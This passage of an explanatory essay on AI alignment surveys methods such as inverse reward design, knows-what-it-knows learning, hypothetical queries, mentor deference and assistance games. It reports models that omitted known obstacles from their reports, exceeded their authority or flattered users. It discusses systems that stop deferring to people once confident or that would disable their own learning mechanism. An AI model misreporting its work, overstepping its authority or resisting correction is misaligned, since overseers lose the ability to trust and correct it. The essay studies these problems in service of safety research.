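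Inaccurate reports are a particular problem for any method that learns from human judgements, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error. The problem seems to persist in later models. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

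Still, OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra better than it had handled GPT-4o. In 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o despite testers' doubts because users liked it. It held back Astra, a more capable model, in 2026 because of its own evaluations. Those evaluations looked for faults OpenAI already knew about, since earlier models had exceeded their authority in public.

### Failures that users do not report

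A list of repaired failures includes only those that somebody recognised. Suppose a system has 100 faults and people can recognise 40 of them. If developers fix all 40, they will have fixed every fault that people can recognise, but 60 will remain. Faults in outcomes that are too complicated for people to judge would mostly be among those 60.

Developers are trying to find more of these hidden faults. OpenAI has described using AI judges to look for shifts in users' mood during a conversation. A person asking for advice might keep talking to the assistant while growing more discouraged, without ever saying that anything is wrong. This method could reveal harm that users don't report with a thumbs-down, but only if the harm affects how they write. A user flattered by the April 2025 version of GPT-4o might have sounded happier, and the damage from bad financial advice may appear years after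 the conversation ends.

Deployed systems are used so much that they provide strong evidence about ordinary requests. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurred once in 100 million conversations would still happen about five times a week, and the worst cases might well attract attention. Few experiments could detect anything so rare. But the conversations are mostly about homework, recipes, code and personal troubles. Even if all of them went well, they would provide little evidence about a plan to rebuild a city, because almost nobody has let a chatbot carry out such a plan.

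## Systems that detect unfamiliar outcomes and ask

A system that has learned from ordinary requests may not have the data to determine the value of a plan to rebuild a city. If it could detect this, it could ask someone or leave the plan alone, and would not have to value the plan correctly itself. Asking would help only if the person knew the answer.

### Learning with a limited number of questions

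*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for algorithms that can decline to answer. For each input, the algorithm must either predict the value to within a margin ε or output "I don't know", after which it observes the answer. One wrong prediction makes the run a failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen level δ. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also stay below a fixed limit. The standard applies even if an adversary picks the inputs, so it suits systems whose decisions affect what they encounter next.

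In the main example, a traveller repeatedly chooses between three routes without knowing what each stretch of road costs. Each stretch has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0. Every route includes four stretches with the features (1, 1, 1), plus the stretches in the table.

| Route | Other stretches | True cost | Estimated cost if every weight is 1 |
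|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0, 1) twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | (1, 0, 0) | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) | 14 | 14 |

The traveller tries the middle route and finds that (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these costs exactly. An algorithm that adopts those weights will always take the middle route and never learn that the top one has a lower cost.

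A knows-what-it-knows algorithm instead works out which costs follow from the data. The features (0, 1, 1) equal (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), so the stretch with those features must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. No combination of the observed features gives (0, 0, 1), so its cost is unknown. Once the algorithm observes that cost, it can calculate all the others. With d features, it never needs more than d such observations. The traveller can try the unknown road, but a system facing an irreversible outcome would have to ask.

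The same check flags the noisy parkland plan. If residents say that a plan with scores of (3, 3) is worth 6, then a plan with scores of (2, 2) must be worth 4, but their answer doesn't determine the value of the parkland plan, which scores (10, −10). The system asks them about it and learns that it is worth 0. Only weights of 1 and 1 fit both answers, so the system can now value every plan correctly.

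### Why the number of questions grows

Inconsistent answers make learning slower. Li and colleagues' formula for a biased coin requires about 1,060 answers to estimate how often residents would approve a single plan, to within 5 percentage points and with 99% confidence. For a linear function with noisy answers, their limit grows roughly in proportion to d³/ε⁴, where d is the number of attributes and ε is the permitted error. Going from 2 attributes to 20 multiplies the limit by 1,000, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 16.

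An algorithm can also learn from fewer observations if it is given the form of the function. Li and colleagues describe a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present and a certain peacemaker is not. Twenty patrons can form about a million different groups, so an algorithm that stores the result for each group may need a million observations. If it is given the form of the rule, it only has to identify the right pair of patrons, which takes at most 380 observations.

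Some rules are easy to state but very hard to learn without mistakes. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it meets every condition on an unknown list, drawn from n possible conditions. An algorithm that must never be wrong may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions (about 1,000 for 20 conditions and 10¹⁵ for 100), because a "no" means only that the plan broke some condition on the list, without identifying which one.

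If the algorithm may reject every doubtful plan, it makes at most n + 1 mistakes, all of them rejections of good plans. That is far fewer than the number of questions it might need if it asked about doubtful plans instead. But it can learn from a mistake only if somebody notices that it rejected a good plan.

The promise of accuracy also holds only if the true function belongs to the class the algorithm considers. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this a strong assumption. They describe a variant that relaxes it, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear functions. They knew of efficient algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of hypotheses or linear functions of a few variables, neither of which includes neural-network reward models.

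### Choosing which question to ask

Taylor and colleagues use the term *inductive ambiguity identification* for the problem of noticing when training data leave a classification open and asking people only then. A system can keep several hypotheses that fit the data and ask when their predictions differ, but this works only if the right hypothesis is among them. Another method, conformal prediction, assumes that new cases resemble the old ones and returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues consider that insufficient when a single error could be disastrous.

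A system can ask many questions and still miss the important ambiguity. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* discusses the program that learned to recognise sunny photographs instead of tanks. To refine its concept, the program might show people meaningless images of medium brightness. They would correctly answer that these contain no tanks, and the program would conclude that only very bright images count as tanks. It needed a second explanation of the original labels. Arbital suggests looking for one by blocking the concept the program has already learned, then checking whether it can learn a substantially different one that also fits.

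Soares points out that a system may find too many ambiguities. Suppose that in its training data, outcomes with happy people are rated highly and outcomes with suffering people are rated poorly. The system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another on differences in elevation. The programmers would lose interest before it asked whether the people need brains. If 10,000 features never varied in the data, asking about each one would take 10,000 questions, and asking about every pair would take about 50 million.

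Soares suggests that a system with a good model of people may already be able to infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. The designers would then have to make it use that information correctly. A commenter on Arbital's essay similarly argued that a fairly sophisticated system could predict how a person would answer, so the problem concerns the system's motivation more than its ability to learn. Another commenter replied that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot rely on already knowing it.

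Language models make Soares's suggestion more practical than it was in 2015, because they can predict many human answers. They are less reliable at recognising the limits of their knowledge. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases.

A system's concepts can also change so that its training data no longer matches them. In another of Soares's examples, programmers teach a system to value diamond by labelling outcomes according to how their carbon atoms are bonded. The system later adopts a model of physics built from protons, neutrons and electrons. If it finds no "atoms" in the new model, it may rate nearly all outcomes the same, although the diamonds are still there.

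### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Instead of asking questions, a system can allow for what its designer probably did not consider. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a hand-written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants in the training environment. They assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour there:

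probability of the stated reward, given the true one ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in training),

where the expected true reward is what the resulting behaviour would earn, and β reflects how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over possible true rewards. Reward functions that would produce the same behaviour in training are treated as equally well supported, apart from any prior preference between them.

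The paper's example is a robot whose designer thought of grass and dirt but not lava. The training environment contains no lava, so the stated reward fits equally well whether lava is terrible, neutral or wonderful. In an illustration with invented numbers, the short route to the goal crosses one square of lava and the detour crosses none.

| True reward for lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
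| −10 | −9.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
| Average of the three | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Worst of the three | −9.4 | 0.2 |

Uncertainty alone does not make a robot cautious, because a robot that maximises the average reward takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions.

They tested this in a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. In the simpler tests, the cautious robot received a label for each type of terrain, including lava, and reliably avoided trouble. In one of these tests, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for the new terrain, and the robot went to the target on which both agreed. It would likewise avoid the noisy parkland plan, which scores −20 if only quiet matters.

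In a harder test, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and had no label for lava. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers, but did worse when the reward was based on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target. Those classifications were not a linear function of the 50 numbers, which made it harder for the robot to find a linear reward that matched the training behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

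Worst-case planning also requires a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward function does not change the preferences it expresses but can change which reward function looks worst for a given plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the average behaviour in training worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, so this reference point might work less well in a very different environment.

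*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states what the method takes as given, including the set of rewards available to the designer and how the system turns a reward into behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used linear rewards and assumed that designers do not make systematic errors.

The method's main advantage for extreme outcomes is that people only have to judge behaviour in familiar settings and never have to judge lava itself. The drawback is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If each plan has 1,000 features, and each feature has an independent 1% chance of being unlike anything in training, only about one plan in 23,000 contains nothing new, so a planner that avoided every new feature would reject nearly every plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the next step to be using the remaining uncertainty to choose questions for the designer.

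### Asking about hypothetical outcomes

A system can ask about a dangerous outcome without bringing it about. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, train a model to predict how an environment changes and use it to construct imaginary sequences of events. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system updates a group of reward models. It constructs four kinds of sequence:

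- ones on which the reward models disagree most;
- ones with the highest predicted reward, to expose outcomes that the models overrate;
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to check what the models treat as unsafe;
- ones that differ most from anything the user has labelled.

The second kind is especially relevant to a system that searches for the highest score, because it shows people the outcomes the system would choose while they can still reject them. The town-planning system would show residents the noisy parkland plan, and a low rating would rule out 2 × green.

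In a navigation task, a program started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during testing. Methods that asked only about behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their programs got caught in it 75% of the time. With hypothetical questions, the reward model identified all the unsafe positions and the program never entered the trap. Asking hypothetical questions also did better than the alternatives in a car-racing game where the training and test conditions were the same.

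The navigation test was designed to favour questions about unvisited places. It also used a program in place of a human user, and the program labelled every position correctly, so the experiment did not test whether people could answer these questions.

The quality of the questions also depends on the model that generates them, because a system cannot ask about an important outcome that its model cannot represent. In a third test, the system started with examples of the handwritten digits 5 to 9 and later had to recognise 0 to 4. It could construct images of the missing digits because the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten digits.

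Reddy and colleagues balance two aims when choosing a question:

usefulness of the sequence + λ × log(its probability under the model of the environment).

A smaller λ allows questions that are less realistic but potentially more informative. Unrealistic questions were essential in the navigation test, but the system worked best in the racing game when the imagined events had to be possible. Reddy and colleagues warn that with λ = 0 the user may not understand what the system is showing. *Reliable prediction* describes the same difficulty, noting that systems that ask about whatever is most ambiguous to them may ask "weird" questions instead of informative ones. One remedy is to draw questions from a realistic model, but that could exclude the outcomes that most need checking.

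*Bayesian Optimization of High-dimensional Outputs with Human Feedback* presents a way to search over text, images or robot movements with fewer questions. People compare a small set of outputs, and the method compresses each output into a few numbers used to reconstruct it and to predict people's preferences. The paper reports a significant improvement over earlier methods. Compression makes the high-dimensional search practical, but it relies on the assumption that a few numbers capture most of what matters. The compressed description could lose a rare but disastrous feature, because such a feature might have little effect on reconstruction or the recorded preferences.

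### Asking a mentor before acting

Some proofs concern systems that can hand a decision to a *mentor*, a person or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyse an idealised agent that considers a set of plausible world models. The agent either follows the policy with the best expected reward under the least favourable model or defers to the mentor.

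"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent does not cause new kinds of events, even if nobody has listed them. Roughly, a model in which a new event ruins everything fits the past as well as a model in which the event is harmless, so a pessimistic agent avoids the event. The agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as its mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero. The proof needs an assumption about which models the agent considers, and the agent would need far more computing power than any real system has.

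*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the reward in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these rewards. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding it in all of them.

They first show that, in general, a system must either keep asking in a fixed share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Under two further assumptions, both the share of rounds in which the system asks and its shortfall compared with the mentor approach zero. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that ordinary online learning can learn, and what is safe in one situation must be a good guide to similar situations. In 2025, Plaut and others extended this approach to environments where actions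 affect later situations and some changes are irreversible.

Even if the system asks in a shrinking share of rounds, the total number of questions can still be large. If the total grew as the number of rounds to the power 0.9, for instance, the system would ask about 250,000 times in a million rounds and 126 million times in a billion. Similar precedents are also hard to find when situations have many attributes. If two situations count as similar only when they fall in the same tenth of the range on every attribute, 20 attributes again give 10²⁰ combinations.

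A mentor may find it easier to choose an action than to make a judgement. For example, a mentor who cannot evaluate a plan to rebuild a city can still decide not to start it. However, these proofs use the mentor as the standard of success, so they don't require the system to find excellent plans that the mentor would never try. Matching the mentor also doesn't protect against a bad plan that the mentor would approve by mistake.

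### Assistance games

An *assistance game* models a person and a system as players who share one utility function, which only the person knows. The system tries to maximise this function while learning about it from what the person does, and the person can choose actions that teach the system. Hadfield-Menell formalised the basic version and showed that uncertainty about utility gives the system a reason to seek supervision.

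Suppose a plan is worth either 10 or −10 to a person, and doing nothing is worth 0. The system can act immediately or ask the person and follow the answer. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

| System's confidence that the plan is good | Act without asking | Follow a person who is always right | Follow a person who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
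| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If a person is never wrong and asking has no downside, the system should always ask. As the system grows more confident, asking helps less, so eventually even a short delay outweighs the benefit. If the person can be wrong, the system should follow their answer only while it is more likely than they are to be wrong. For a person who errs 10% of the time, the system should stop deferring once it is more than 90% confident.

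A system that defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want loses that reason once it is confident that it has learned enough. Yudkowsky has called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Defenders of assistance games can reply that a system should act on its confidence when that confidence is well founded. Hadfield-Menell found that a system must depart from a person's orders to improve on that person's performance.

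The reply fails if the system's confidence is mistaken. Hadfield-Menell also showed that a system whose model of preferences omits something people care about can have a positive probability of continuing to act badly indefinitely. If the town-planning system considers only utility functions that depend on green space, more choices between familiar plans make it more confident that utility is 2 × green. When residents object to the noisy plan, the system treats their objection as a mistake.

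An assistance game still improves on simpler designs. Soares describes a system that rates mechanical imitations of happy people highly but predicts that more training data would lower the rating. By its current standards, the new data would lead to worse results, so it has a reason to remove its own learning mechanism. A system in an assistance game treats the data as evidence about the utility it is supposed to serve, so it has a reason to observe the data, at least until it expects to learn nothing more.

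Designers could prevent the system from ever being more than, say, 80% confident. It would then keep deferring to someone who is right 90% of the time, but it would also repeat that person's mistakes. The person and the system must also interpret each other's signals correctly. Hadfield-Menell studied a game in which the person uses actions purely to communicate. The pair can perform optimally if the system decodes those actions as intended, but arbitrarily badly if it does not.

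### When the person asked cannot judge

A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Suppose the town-planning system asks about the noisy parkland plan, and a resident says it is worth 20 because she imagines the parks but overlooks the traffic. The only weights that fit both her answer and the value of 6 for the plan (3, 3) are 2 and 0. The knows-what-it-knows algorithm now assigns a value of 2 × green to every plan and never asks again. Its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the theorem assumes that the answers come from the true utility function.

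Hypothetical questions carry the same risk, which increases as the outcome gets stranger. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers giving the learning algorithm a model of what evaluators believe. If that model showed that the resident had overlooked the traffic, the algorithm could treat her 20 as a judgement about a quiet park, but it would still need someone to say what the actual plan is worth. The paper identifies conditions under which this kind of ambiguity disappears, and it relaxes the requirement for an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs.

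In an assistance game, a person's poor judgement gives the system a reason to stop following that person's judgement. After training, the evaluators in the first setting of Wen and colleagues' experiment were wrong 58.5% of the time. A system with this information would be right more often if it reversed their verdicts than if it followed them. Assisted judgement could lower the error rate, but mainly for questions that depend on facts people can check.

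Systems could also let people answer "I can't tell" and avoid any outcome that gets that answer. This requires people to recognise when they can't judge an outcome. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, few judgements were highly confident and some of those were wrong, so a system that acted only on confident approvals would not carry out most plans and would still carry out some bad ones. Inverse reward design doesn't rely on people knowing their limits, because it avoids unfamiliar outcomes without asking, but it also misses unfamiliar plans that would have been good.
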